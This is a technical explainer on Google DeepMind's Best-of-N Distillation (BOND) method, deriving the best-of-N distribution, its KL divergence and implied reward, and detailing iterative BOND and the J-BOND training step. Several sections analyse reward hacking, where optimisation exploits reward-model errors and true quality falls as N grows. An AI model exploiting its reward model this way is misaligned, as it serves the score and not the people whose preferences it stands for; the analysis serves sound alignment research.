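# Best-of-N Distillation (BOND), Google DeepMind's method for aligning language models

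## Best-of-N sampling and the distribution that BOND copies

Best-of-N distillation, or BOND, is a method for fine-tuning a language model so that its answers score higher with a model of human preferences. Google DeepMind published it in July 2024, and Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) presented a revised version of the paper, *BOND*, at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The method builds on best-of-N sampling, which asks a model the same question N times, scores the answers and keeps the best one. BOND trains the model until a single answer follows, as nearly as possible, the probability distribution of that best answer. Using the trained model then takes no extra computation, because the additional work is done during training.

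### RLHF and its standard objective

Developers usually train a chat model to predict the next word-piece (token) in a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on example answers, and finally apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) describe an early application to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained their reward model to minimise −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The human data record only which answer people preferred, not a numerical score for each answer.

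The language model in training is called the policy, written π(y): the probability of each possible answer y to a given prompt. (Everything below holds for one prompt at a time.) The reference policy, π_ref, is the fixed model that training starts from, usually the one that comes out of the second stage. Standard RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(y)] − β_RL · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second contains the KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers drawn from the policy, measured in nats, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. The coefficient β_RL is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for this penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps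 the answers close to those the reward model was trained on. Far from those answers, a high score may no longer indicate a good answer, a problem known as reward hacking.

This objective has a known optimum:

π_RL(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β_RL) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) sets it out: the objective equals β_RL · ln Z minus β_RL · KL(π ‖ π_RL), and the second part vanishes only when π is π_RL. Nobody can sample from this optimum directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer, so developers approach it with reinforcement learning. The same objective also covers training on checkable tasks such as mathematics. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, only the source of the reward differs there.

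Sessa and colleagues call BOND "a novel RLHF algorithm". It still learns from human feedback, since it needs human comparisons and a reward model, but it is an alternative to the objective above, which their paper calls standard RLHF.

### Best-of-N sampling and its price

Best-of-N sampling does not change the model's weights. It draws N answers from the reference policy, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. Stiennon and colleagues introduced it for language models, and it has performed surprisingly well compared with far more complex training methods. In OpenAI's WebGPT project, which taught a model to answer questions by browsing the web, the best-of-64 system beat the one trained by reinforcement learning. Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao note in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) that best-of-64 may have won partly because it could visit many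 more websites.

Such comparisons usually measure how much reward a method gains for each nat of KL divergence from the reference policy. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which best-of-N did better than KL-regularised reinforcement learning on a closely related measure. Best-of-N cannot do better than the true optimum π_RL, so the reinforcement learning runs in those experiments did not reach the optimum of their own objective.

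Theory gives some reason to expect best-of-N to come close to that optimum. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that best-of-N and the optimum become equivalent as answers grow long. Their proof assumes that each token is independent of the others and that the reward is a sum over tokens, and no real model meets these assumptions. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, relaxed the first assumption, letting each token depend on a fixed number of earlier ones. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead measured success by how often an answer beats one from the reference policy. They found best-of-N optimal if N is well tuned and the reward model ranks pairs of answers nearly correctly.

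The drawback of best-of-N sampling is that every answer that reaches a user takes N generations and N scorings. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but saves no computation. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) puts the loss of throughput at a factor of N. A service that used best-of-16 would need roughly sixteen times the hardware for generation. BOND is meant to remove this extra computation, which requires knowing exactly which distribution to train towards.

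### The best-of-N distribution

Two probabilities describe how an answer y ranks among the reference policy's answers to the same prompt. The first, p<(y), is the probability that a random answer from the reference policy scores strictly lower than y. The second, p≤(y), is the probability that it scores no higher than y, and is called the reward quantile of y. An answer with p≤(y) = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of the reference policy's answers.

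Now draw N answers in order and ask how y can come out as the winner. Suppose y first appears at draw number i. Then the i − 1 draws before it must all be strictly worse, which has probability p<(y)^(i−1). Draw i must be y itself, with probability π_ref(y). The N − i draws after it must be no better, with probability p≤(y)^(N−i). These cases exclude one another, so their probabilities add up over i from 1 to N. Taking the common factor p≤(y)^(N−1) out of the sum leaves the paper's Theorem 1:

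π_BoN(y) = π_ref(y) · A(y) · B(y)

A(y) = p≤(y)^(N−1)

B(y) = Σ [p<(y)/p≤(y)]^(i−1), for i = 1 to N

(A reader who checks this against the appendix of the ICLR version will find two misprints. One exponent appears as N − i − 1 where it should be N − i, and the last condition should apply to draws after i, not before. The theorem itself is correct.)

Factor A is mainly responsible for favoring better answers. It is 1 for the best possible answer and shrinks exponentially in N for all others. At N = 16, it is 0.5^15 for an answer of median quality, or about one in 33,000. Factor B corrects for the chance of drawing the same answer more than once and lies between 1 and N. For the worst answer it is exactly 1, since that answer wins only if all N draws produce it. For a good answer that is individually improbable, as most long free-form answers are, p< and p≤ are nearly equal and B is close to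 N.

Sessa and colleagues assume that no two answers tie, or that some fixed rule breaks the ties. Then p≤(y) − p<(y) is just π_ref(y), the sum collapses, and the theorem takes a form that Beirami and colleagues derived directly:

π_BoN(y) = p≤(y)^N − p<(y)^N

In this version, the first term is the probability that all N draws are no better than y, and the second is the probability that all N are strictly worse. Without ties, the difference is the probability that the best draw is y. When rewards tie, as they often do when a checker marks answers right or wrong, the difference is the probability that the best draw is any of the responses tied with y. If ties go to the earliest draw, Theorem 1 implies that these responses share that probability in proportion to π_ref.

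Suppose, for example, that a prompt has only four possible answers, ranked from worst to best, and that N = 4.

| Answer | π_ref | p≤ | A | B | π_BoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.064 | 1.00 | 0.026 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.343 | 2.08 | 0.214 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 2.85 | 0.416 |
| Best | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 3.44 | 0.344 |

The worst answer was originally the most likely and is now almost never chosen. The best answer is more than three times as likely as before, but it is still not the most common, because about two times out of three it is not among the four draws. Best-of-N can only choose from answers sampled from the reference policy. Since A never exceeds 1 and B never exceeds N, no answer can become more than N times as likely as it was.

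### How far best-of-N moves from the reference policy

When no single answer has noticeable probability, the KL divergence between the best-of-N distribution and the reference policy depends on N alone. The reward quantile u of a random reference answer is then uniform between 0 and 1, and the quantile of the best of N has density N·u^(N−1). The divergence is the average of ln(N·u^(N−1)) under that density. Because the average of ln u is −1/N, this comes to

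KL(π_BoN ‖ π_ref) = ln N − (N−1)/N

or 0.19 nats at N = 2, 0.64 at N = 4 and 1.84 at N = 16. Growth is slow. OpenAI's post estimated that best-of-N would need an N of about 60,000 to reach 10 nats, a distance that reinforcement learning covers routinely.

Stiennon and colleagues used the formula in 2020. Hilton and Gao stated that it is exact for distributions without point masses, meaning that no single outcome has positive probability, and Sessa and colleagues credit a later note by Hilton, *KL divergence of max-of-n* (2023). Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula is only an upper bound when answers are discrete, as they are for language models, although much of the literature had treated it as exact there too. Their counterexample has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. At most, the policy always gives the better answer, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2,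 or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as N increases. In the four-answer case above, the true divergence is 0.59 nats, while the formula gives 0.64.

The formula's error depends on the prompt. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is at most 2N(N−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error at N = 16 is below 0.0005 nats, which is negligible. For a prompt with few plausible answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", they found the formula loose at an N of about 20. Using the formula to place best-of-N on a chart of reward against KL divergence can make best-of-N look slightly worse than it is, but not better.

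Beirami and colleagues also showed that, judged by the reward model itself, the best of N beats a fresh reference answer at most N/(N+1) of the time, because the fresh answer has at least a 1 in N + 1 chance of being the best of all N + 1. The maximum win rate is therefore 67% at N = 2, 80% at N = 4 and 94% at N = 16. Going from 4 to 16 adds 14 percentage points to this maximum and nearly triples the divergence.

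### The reward that best-of-N maximises

Theorem 1 and the optimum of standard RLHF have the same shape: both multiply the reference policy by a factor that depends on the answer. Setting the two factors equal and taking logarithms shows which reward would make best-of-N the exact optimum of the standard objective:

r_BOND(y) = ln p≤(y) + ln B(y)/(N−1), with β_BOND = 1/(N−1)

The first term is the logarithm of the reward quantile. The second comes from the correction factor and lies between 0 and (ln N)/(N−1), which is 0.46 at N = 4 and 0.18 at N = 16. When individual answers are improbable, the second term is also nearly the same for almost all of them, and adding a constant to every reward has no effect. The BOND reward is therefore roughly the log reward quantile.

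Almost any target distribution is the optimum of the standard objective for some reward, which can be found by working backwards, so an equivalence of this kind is not significant by itself. This one is useful because the reward is simple. That reward differs from the raw score, and Amini and colleagues note that best-of-N is not in general the optimum for the raw score. Balasundaram and Rameshwar showed that, for continuous rewards, best-of-N is optimal for the raw score if and only if the scores of reference answers follow a particular exponential curve up to some maximum. This condition means that the raw score is already a log quantile, up to shift and scale.

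The form of the reward implies that N sets the strength of the regularisation, with coefficient β_BOND = 1/(N − 1). At N = 1 the coefficient is infinite and the policy stays at the reference. At N = 2 it is 1, at N = 16 it is 1/15, and as N grows without limit the policy produces only the top-scoring answer. Amini and colleagues reached the same interpretation through a lower bound on their own training objective. The bound is N − 1 times the expected log quantile, minus the KL divergence from the reference. β_BOND is not directly comparable with the β_RL of an ordinary run, because β_BOND weighs divergence against log quantiles, while β_RL weighs it against reward in the reward model's own units.

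Best-of-N depends only on how the answers rank, so any transformation of the scores that preserves their order leaves the target distribution unchanged. Under the standard objective, by contrast, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β_RL, and a single outlying score can dominate. The drawback of ignoring scale is that best-of-N shifts the distribution just as much for a prompt whose answers are about equally good as for one whose answers differ enormously, whereas the standard objective would put most of its divergence on the second.

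The logarithm also makes the reward more sensitive to differences between bad answers than between good ones. Moving an answer from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises the reward as much as moving it from the 50th to the top. In the four-answer case, the BOND rewards are −0.92, −0.11, 0.24 and 0.41, so the step from worst to third-best is nearly five times the step from second-best to best. A policy therefore gains far more reward by avoiding bad answers than by improving good ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this uneven sensitivity, together with the dependence on rank alone, makes the BOND reward harder to hack than the raw score.

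## Setting the training objective: quantiles, divergence and N

Training towards the best-of-N distribution requires an estimate of each answer's reward quantile, a measure of the policy's distance from that distribution, and a choice of N. Sessa and colleagues worked out all three on a small summarisation model before moving to larger chat models.

### Estimating the reward quantile

The quantile p≤(y) is a probability over every answer the reference policy might give, so nobody can compute it exactly. The simplest estimate is the share of k answers, sampled from the reference policy for the same prompt, that score no higher than y. Sessa and colleagues used k = 16 for each prompt and reported that even a small sample worked very well.

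A 16-sample estimate is still coarse. It moves in steps of 1/16 and has a standard error of up to 0.125. An answer at the 5th percentile scores below all 16 samples 44% of the time. The estimate is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so an implementation needs a floor. About 64% of best-of-16 answers come from the top sixteenth of the reference distribution. The estimate there is often exactly 1, which makes a very good answer indistinguishable from the best one.

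Anyone coding the method from the paper should also watch for an error in the practical reward. The section on divergences gives it as the estimated quantile, while the section on J-BOND gives it as the quantile's logarithm, which the theory requires. Both forms omit the correction factor for repeated draws, which the paper reports matters little.

Sampling estimates the quantile separately for each prompt, even when two prompts have very similar score distributions. As an alternative, Sessa and colleagues trained a model to predict the quantile. The quantile p≤(y) is the probability that a random reference answer y′ satisfies r(y′) ≤ r(y), so a binary classifier that learns to predict from the prompt and y whether this inequality holds also learns the quantile. They started the classifier from the reference policy's weights and trained it alongside the policy with cross-entropy loss, using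 one reference answer per prompt at each update.

At N = 8, the learned classifier and the 16-sample estimate led to very similar log quantiles and divergences from the target. The classifier avoids drawing 15 of the 16 reference samples, but the developer has to train and run a second language model. The comparison covers one task and one value of N, and the authors describe the classifier's design as naive. For example, it doesn't force a higher-scoring answer to get a higher predicted quantile.

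### Two divergences and how each fails

The KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions, so there are two ways to measure the gap between the policy and the best-of-N target. The forward KL averages over answers from the target, and its gradient with respect to the policy's weights is

∇KL(π_BoN ‖ π) = −E[∇ ln π(y)], with y drawn from π_BoN

Gradient descent on this term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the responses chosen by best-of-N sampling. This half of the method needs no quantile estimate, because picking the highest-reward response out of N already gives a sample from the best-of-N distribution.

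The backward KL averages over the policy's own answers. Differentiating it gives the average of ∇ ln π(y) · [ln π(y) − ln π_BoN(y)], since the one remaining term averages to zero. The best-of-N formula says that ln π_BoN(y) equals ln π_ref(y) + (N − 1) · r_BOND(y), up to a constant, where r_BOND is roughly the log quantile. Substituting this gives

∇KL(π ‖ π_BoN) = −(N − 1) · E[∇ ln π(y) · (r_BOND(y) − β_BOND · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)))], with y drawn from π

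where β_BOND = 1/(N − 1). (One intermediate line in the ICLR appendix divides the reward by N − 1 where it should multiply. The final gradient is correct.) This is the update of REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm that samples an answer and makes it more or less likely according to its return. The return here is the BOND reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy. To reduce noise, Sessa and colleagues subtract the average return of the other answers in the batch.

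Both divergences are zero when the policy matches the target exactly, but training stops short of that, and the two penalise different mistakes. Suppose the target splits its probability equally between two styles of summary and the policy gives one of them only 1%. The forward KL is then 1.61 nats and the backward KL 0.64. If the policy stops producing that style, the forward KL becomes infinite, but the backward KL rises only to 0.69. Minimising the backward KL alone can therefore produce a policy whose outputs vary very little, and once the policy has stopped producing a style, it has no samples of it to relearn from.

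The opposite mistake is to keep bad answers. If the policy gives 10% of its probability to answers that make up 0.1% of the target, the forward KL is only 0.10 nats, against 0.37 for the backward KL. Fine-tuning on winning answers uses no losing ones, so the policy can still give probability to answers that best-of-N would almost always reject.

BOND combines the two in a Jeffreys divergence:

J_β(π ‖ π_BoN) = (1 − β) · KL(π_BoN ‖ π) + β · KL(π ‖ π_BoN)

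At β = 0 only the forward part remains, at β = 1 only the backward part remains, and β = 0.5 weighs them equally. The factor N − 1 in the backward gradient affects the balance between the two parts when a developer adds them, so leaving it out at N = 16 would cut the backward part to a fifteenth of its proper weight.

### The XSum test of the divergence

Sessa and colleagues compared the three settings on XSum, a dataset of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. The policy was T5, an older Google language model, already fine-tuned on example summaries. The reward model, also a T5, measured factual consistency by scoring whether the article entails the summary. They trained with β = 0, 0.5 and 1 at each of N = 4, 8 and 16. According to the 2024 version of their paper, they estimated both divergences from the target every 500 steps, using 32 reference samples per prompt.

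At all three values of N, β = 0.5 reduced both divergences, while runs that minimized only one divergence did well mainly on that one. On the average log quantile, β = 0.5 did about as well as pure backward KL, and pure forward KL did clearly worse. This is good evidence that the mixture fits the target better. It doesn't establish whether readers would prefer the resulting summaries, because the same entailment model supplied the scores for training and evaluation. A later ablation on Gemma 7B also favored β = 0.5.

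### Choosing N, or reaching it in rounds

A larger N sets a higher-reward target but makes training harder. The target probability is proportional to p≤(y)^(N−1), so a larger N amplifies any error in the estimated quantile. Suppose 8 of the 16 samples score no higher than some answer, and a slightly different draw would have given 9. That one sample raises the answer's target probability by 42% at N = 4 and almost sixfold at N = 16. The forward KL also needs N fresh answers for every training example, which takes too much compute when N is large. A large N also makes the policy more likely to exploit the reward model's errors.

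Sessa and colleagues avoid the first two problems by building up to a large N over several rounds, each with a small n. If N² draws are split into N groups of N, the best of the group winners is also the best of all N² draws. Best-of-N sampling from a best-of-N distribution is therefore the same as best-of-N² sampling from the original, and M rounds of best-of-n amount to best-of-n^M. Iterative BOND trains the policy towards the best-of-n distribution of an anchor, which starts as a copy of the reference policy. After a number of steps, the trained policy becomes the new anchor and the process repeats.

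Ten rounds of best-of-2 correspond to best-of-1,024. Each round needs at most two anchor answers for a best-of-2 example, whereas sampling from best-of-1,024 directly needs 1,024 reference answers. By the usual KL formula, the ten rounds move the policy about 5.9 nats from the reference policy. The first round adds 0.19 nats, and the increase per round soon approaches 0.69. However, 5.9 is an upper bound that may be loose at this N. Under the error bound of Beirami and colleagues, the formula could overstate the distance by about 2 nats even if no answer has a probability above one in a million.

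The equivalence also assumes that each round copies its target perfectly. In practice each copy is somewhat imperfect, and the next round starts from it. A style that the policy loses in round three is missing from the target in round four, even if best-of-1,024 sampling from the original model would often have chosen it. After ten rounds, "best-of-1,024" is therefore a rough guide to how strongly training has optimized the policy, whose actual distribution may differ from that of best-of-1,024 sampling.

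On XSum, Sessa and colleagues ran the iterative method with n = 2 and n = 4, using β = 0.5 and replacing the anchor every 1,000 steps. They compared it with runs with fixed targets of N = 4, 8 and 16. Reward and log quantile levelled off in the fixed runs, soonest for the smallest N. Both kept rising in the iterative runs, faster with n = 4 than with n = 2. All the runs lay on essentially the same curve when log quantile was plotted against KL divergence from the reference policy.

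Iteration therefore made training more convenient but did not increase the reward for a given divergence. With a fixed N, the target limits how far the policy should move. Iteration removes this safeguard, so the developer has to decide when to stop.

### Does a rank-based reward resist hacking?

Sessa and colleagues conjecture that the BOND reward is harder to hack than a raw score. This is partly right, because a response that ranks first gets the same reward no matter how far its score exceeds the others. But an outlier still ranks first, and best-of-N makes it up to N times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

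How much harm this does depends on how true quality varies with rank. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this exact. Let u be an answer's quantile under the reward model and r_t(u) the true quality of answers at that quantile. Expected true quality under best-of-N is the average of r_t(u) when u has density N·u^(N−1), and the point at which more samples start to hurt is the N that satisfies

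∫ r_t(u) · (1 + N ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

The raw scores do not appear anywhere in this condition. Consider a reward model that ranks answers perfectly except that its top 1% are worthless, so that r_t(u) = u up to 0.99 and 0 above it. This reward model orders about 98% of random pairs correctly. Even so, the best N is only 9 or 10:

| N | Rounds of best-of-2 | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
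| 1 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.79 |
| 64 | 6 | 0.51 |
| 1,024 | 10 | below 0.0001 |

The reward model's own scores would improve on every row.

Experiments had shown the same rise and fall before BOND. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then optimised against the small models and measured the large model's score. Under best-of-n, that score followed d·(α − β·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted for each small reward model. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines, so best-of-n overoptimised even though it uses only ranks. They chose the formula using results for n up to 1,000,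 and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

The conjecture is comparative, so the fairer test compares best-of-n with reinforcement learning on raw scores. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the true score and to lower it. When they compared the methods at equal scores under the small reward model, the results were much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak true score. This doesn't support the idea that using ranks protects against overoptimization. The evidence is also old, since it comes from GPT-3 models, and most of the reinforcement learning runs had no explicit KL penalty. It also covers best-of-n sampling rather than a policy trained to imitate it.

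How far N can safely go depends heavily on the preference data. According to *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025), Dubois and colleagues found in 2023 that best-of-N got worse beyond N = 16 with 25% label noise, which is about the level of disagreement in real human annotations. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) varied the amount of data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and N up to 8,192. The best achievable true reward grew roughly as the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. Their theory suggests increasing the KL budget in step with ln M, so ten times as much data would justify about 2.3 more nats, or three further rounds of best-of-2. This rule gives only a growth rate, so a developer still has to measure the starting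 point. The square-root law fitted an idealised form of standard RLHF, which uses raw scores, almost equally well.

### When best-of-N is optimal

Gui and colleagues showed in 2024 that best-of-N is essentially optimal in win rate against the reference policy for a given KL divergence. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) cites this result as a reason for distilling best-of-N. Best-of-2, for example, has a KL divergence of 0.19 nats from the reference policy and wins 66.7% of comparisons, while the best possible policy at that divergence wins 67.6%. But if the reward model decides which response wins, this optimality doesn't protect against the reward model's errors.

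Sriraman and Block instead evaluate best-of-N by the true reward. They measure the reward model's error ε as the share of random pairs of reference answers that it orders wrongly. Their bound on how far best-of-N falls short of a better policy has two parts. One shrinks as N grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The other is proportional to N · ε · ln(1/ε) and represents reward hacking. Balancing the two parts gives their optimality result, which holds up to a logarithmic factor.

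Huang and colleagues had found in 2025 that best-of-N is suboptimal for expected true reward. Their finding is compatible with the win-rate result, because one answer in a million that does enormous harm can greatly lower the average reward while hardly changing the win rate. The win-rate result therefore offers little reassurance to a developer worried about rare, severe failures.

Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that draws at random from the top 1/M of the sampled answers. With M fixed, their guarantee no longer worsens as the number of samples grows, but practitioners still have to choose M. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), combining several reward models, another remedy, reduces reward hacking without eliminating it, and a regularised form of best-of-N with strong theoretical guarantees is too cautious at moderate N.

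For iterative BOND, the most useful recent result concerns problems with checkable answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, showed that best-of-2 improves accuracy exactly when a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. At large N, only the highest-scoring answers of each kind matter. If both kinds have bell-shaped score distributions, and wrong answers have a lower mean but a wider spread, accuracy first rises and then falls. The turning point is roughly

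N* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct and wrong answers. With a gap of 1 between the means, N* is about 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5, and about 3,000 if they differ by 0.25. On 2,878 pairings of a problem with a model, each with 10,000 answers, wrong answers did often have the wider spread.

The best-of-2 condition applies to any starting distribution, including an anchor that has already been through several rounds. A reward model may easily meet it on the reference policy's answers but fail it on the anchor's, because the wrong answers that remain after those rounds are the ones it scores highly. Where correctness can be checked, a developer can sample from the current anchor before each round and count how often correct answers outscore wrong ones. Once that share falls below half, another round would lower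 accuracy even if the distillation were perfect.

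## Running J-BOND step by step

J-BOND is the version of BOND that Sessa and colleagues built for large chat models. Like iterative BOND, it trains the model towards the best-of-2 distribution of an anchor, but the anchor moves slightly after every step instead of jumping at long intervals. The J stands for the Jeffreys divergence, which the method uses as its loss. J-BOND generates only three answers per prompt, whereas the summarisation experiments used 16 samples per prompt for the quantile estimate alone. Sessa and colleagues accepted a cruder quantile estimate because generating text is the main bottleneck in this kind of training.

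### One training step

The policy and the anchor both start as copies of the reference policy. For every prompt in a batch, a training step then does the following:

1. Draw one answer y from the policy and two answers from the anchor, and score all three with the reward model.
2. Fine-tune the policy on the higher-scoring anchor answer, y_best. This is the forward KL part.
3. Compute the log-ratio ℓ = ln π(y) − ln π_anchor(y) and the return R = r_J(y) − ℓ. The reward r_J(y) is −ln 16 if y scores below both anchor answers, and 0 otherwise.
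4. Subtract a baseline b, the average return of the other policy answers in the batch, and apply the policy gradient to y. This is the backward KL part.
5. Add a further penalty on the KL divergence from the anchor, with weight γ.

Averaged over the batch, the policy's weights move in the direction

(1 − β) · ∇ ln π(y_best) + β · (R − b) · ∇ ln π(y) − γ · ℓ · ∇ ln π(y)

(The last sign is the correct one, and differs from the printed algorithm.) The anchor's weights then follow as an exponential moving average of the policy's:

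θ_anchor ← (1 − η) · θ_anchor + η · θ

With a best-of-2 target, N − 1 equals 1, so ℓ has a weight of 1 in the backward part's return. The lower-scoring anchor answer serves only as a comparison for y and contributes no gradient of its own.

In code, ℓ has to be a fixed number that multiplies the gradient of ln π(y). If the software differentiates ℓ as a loss term instead, its gradient averages to zero and the penalty only adds noise. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested both versions by training two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Training was stable with the log-ratio in the reward, where it is a fixed number, but became unstable at several penalty strengths when the log-ratio was differentiated in the loss. The simplest safe implementation of J-BOND gives y the single fixed weight β · (r_J − b) − (β + γ) · ℓ.

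In J-BOND, ln π(y) is a sum over all the tokens in an answer, but fine-tuning code often averages over them instead. If the forward part averages while the backward part sums, a 200-token answer gets 1/200 of the weight it should have in the forward part.

J-BOND also has different hardware requirements from ordinary REINFORCE, which generates text only from the policy. In J-BOND, the anchor generates two thirds of the answers, and both models change at every step, so the generation software has to load two new sets of weights each time. After the start, the update never uses the original reference policy, but a developer still needs a copy to measure the KL divergence from it.

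### Where −ln 16 comes from

The ideal reward is the log quantile, ln p, where p is now the share of the anchor's answers that score no higher than y. Two anchor answers give a very poor estimate of p, since the estimate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Sessa and colleagues therefore replaced ln p with a reward that takes a negative value α when y is worse than both anchor answers and 0 otherwise. Penalising only the worst case imitates the shape of the logarithm, which is steepest for bad answers. They also tried a separate reward for when y is worse than only one of the two anchor answers and saw no gain.

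A random anchor answer beats y with probability 1 − p, so both do with probability (1 − p)², and the expected reward is α(1 − p)². Sessa and colleagues chose α so that this equals the ideal reward for an answer of median quality:

α · (1 − 0.5)² = ln 0.5, so α = −4 ln 2 = −ln 16 ≈ −2.77

The two rewards agree at the median by construction, and elsewhere they compare as follows:

| Quantile p | Expected J-BOND reward, −2.77(1 − p)² | Ideal reward, ln p |
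|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −2.72 | −4.61 |
| 0.10 | −2.25 | −2.30 |
| 0.25 | −1.56 | −1.39 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.75 | −0.17 | −0.29 |
| 0.90 | −0.03 | −0.11 |

J-BOND's penalty is close to the ideal one down to about the 10th percentile. Below that, the ideal penalty grows without limit, while J-BOND's never exceeds 2.77, so J-BOND penalizes the very worst answers much less than best-of-2 sampling implies.

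The size of this effect follows from the standard RLHF optimum. If the anchor stayed fixed and only the backward part applied, the policy would multiply the anchor's probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(−2.77(1 − p)²). When no single answer is likely, the average quantile under that policy is 0.68, compared with 0.67 for true best-of-2, so the crude reward does no worse on average. But answers from the anchor's bottom 1% would make up 0.12% of the policy's output, twelve times the 0.01% under best-of-2.

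The forward part does little to correct this. Further rounds help more, because each time the anchor catches up, the backward part can cut the worst answers by another factor of about eight. A developer mainly concerned with rare, very bad answers could draw more anchor samples and use an estimated log quantile with a floor, though this would require more generation.

### A worked update

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the policy's answer scores 0.2 and the two anchor answers score 0.5 and 0.9. The policy is somewhat more likely than the anchor to give the policy's answer, with ℓ = 0.5.

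The policy's answer is worse than the other two, so r_J = −2.77 and the return is −2.77 − 0.5 = −3.27. With a baseline of −1.00, the difference is −2.27. At β = 0.5, the backward part gives the policy's answer a weight of −1.14, which makes it less likely. The forward part gives the anchor answer that scored 0.9 a weight of +0.5, which makes it more likely. If γ is also 0.5, the extra KL term adds −0.25, so the total weight on the policy's answer is −1.39.

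If the policy's answer had scored 0.6 instead, its reward would have been 0, its return −0.5 and its backward weight +0.25. The backward part would then have made the answer more likely, even though one anchor answer scored higher. A score of 0.95 or 50 would have given the same result, because the backward part only teaches the policy to avoid producing the worst of the three answers.

Subtracting the baseline turns a reward of 0 into a positive learning signal. At the first step the policy and the anchor are identical, so the policy's answer is the worst of the three a third of the time, and the average return is −2.77/3, or −0.92. Barring ties, this average is the same for every prompt because the reward depends only on rank. That helps because J-BOND draws only one policy answer per prompt, so the baseline has to come from other prompts.

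The same reasoning gives an easy way to check a run. The share of policy answers that score below both anchor answers starts at one third and would be one sixth if the policy matched the best-of-2 target exactly. If the share stays at one third, the policy isn't improving on its anchor. If it settles near one sixth while the reward stops rising, the policy has reached its target and the anchor has probably stopped changing.

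### Published settings and ablations

Sessa and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on conversational prompts. They used a batch size of 128, the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 100 warm-up steps, and β = 0.5. If the batch size counts prompts, each step generates and scores 384 answers. For their main 7B run they set η = 0.02 but do not give γ, so readers cannot reproduce that run exactly from the paper.

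**β** sets the balance between the two divergences. Google DeepMind tested β = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on Gemma 7B. The best reward/KL trade-off came at 0.5, and mixtures did better than either divergence alone. This is consistent with the summarisation results, and 0.5 is a sensible default.

**The moving average.** The researchers also used Gemma 7B, with γ = 0, to compare a moving-average anchor with η = 0.02 to one that copied the policy every 50 steps. The reward rose equally fast with both, but the KL divergence from the reference policy grew much more slowly with the moving average. The researchers regard the two anchors as roughly equal in speed, but the weights in the moving average are about 49 steps old on average, while a copy replaced every 50 steps is about 25 steps old on average. Part of the benefit might therefore come from using an older anchor rather than a smoother one.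 A run that copied the policy every 100 steps would help to separate these explanations.

Independent evidence also favours moving anchors. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. Replacing the fixed anchor in their KL penalty with a moving average raised average accuracy over seven datasets from 31.2% to 34.8%. Their anchor only supplies a penalty, whereas J-BOND's also generates the training target, so their preferred speed may not carry over. It was far slower than J-BOND's: they kept 99% of the old anchor at each update and updated only every 10 steps. (Their η is the share kept, which corresponds to 1 − η in J-BOND.)

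**η** sets how fast the anchor moves. On Gemma 2B with γ = 0, reward rose faster with each increase in η, from 0.01 to 0.05 to 0.1. Sessa and colleagues report only the reward for this comparison, so it doesn't show whether faster anchors also led to more KL divergence for the same gain in reward.

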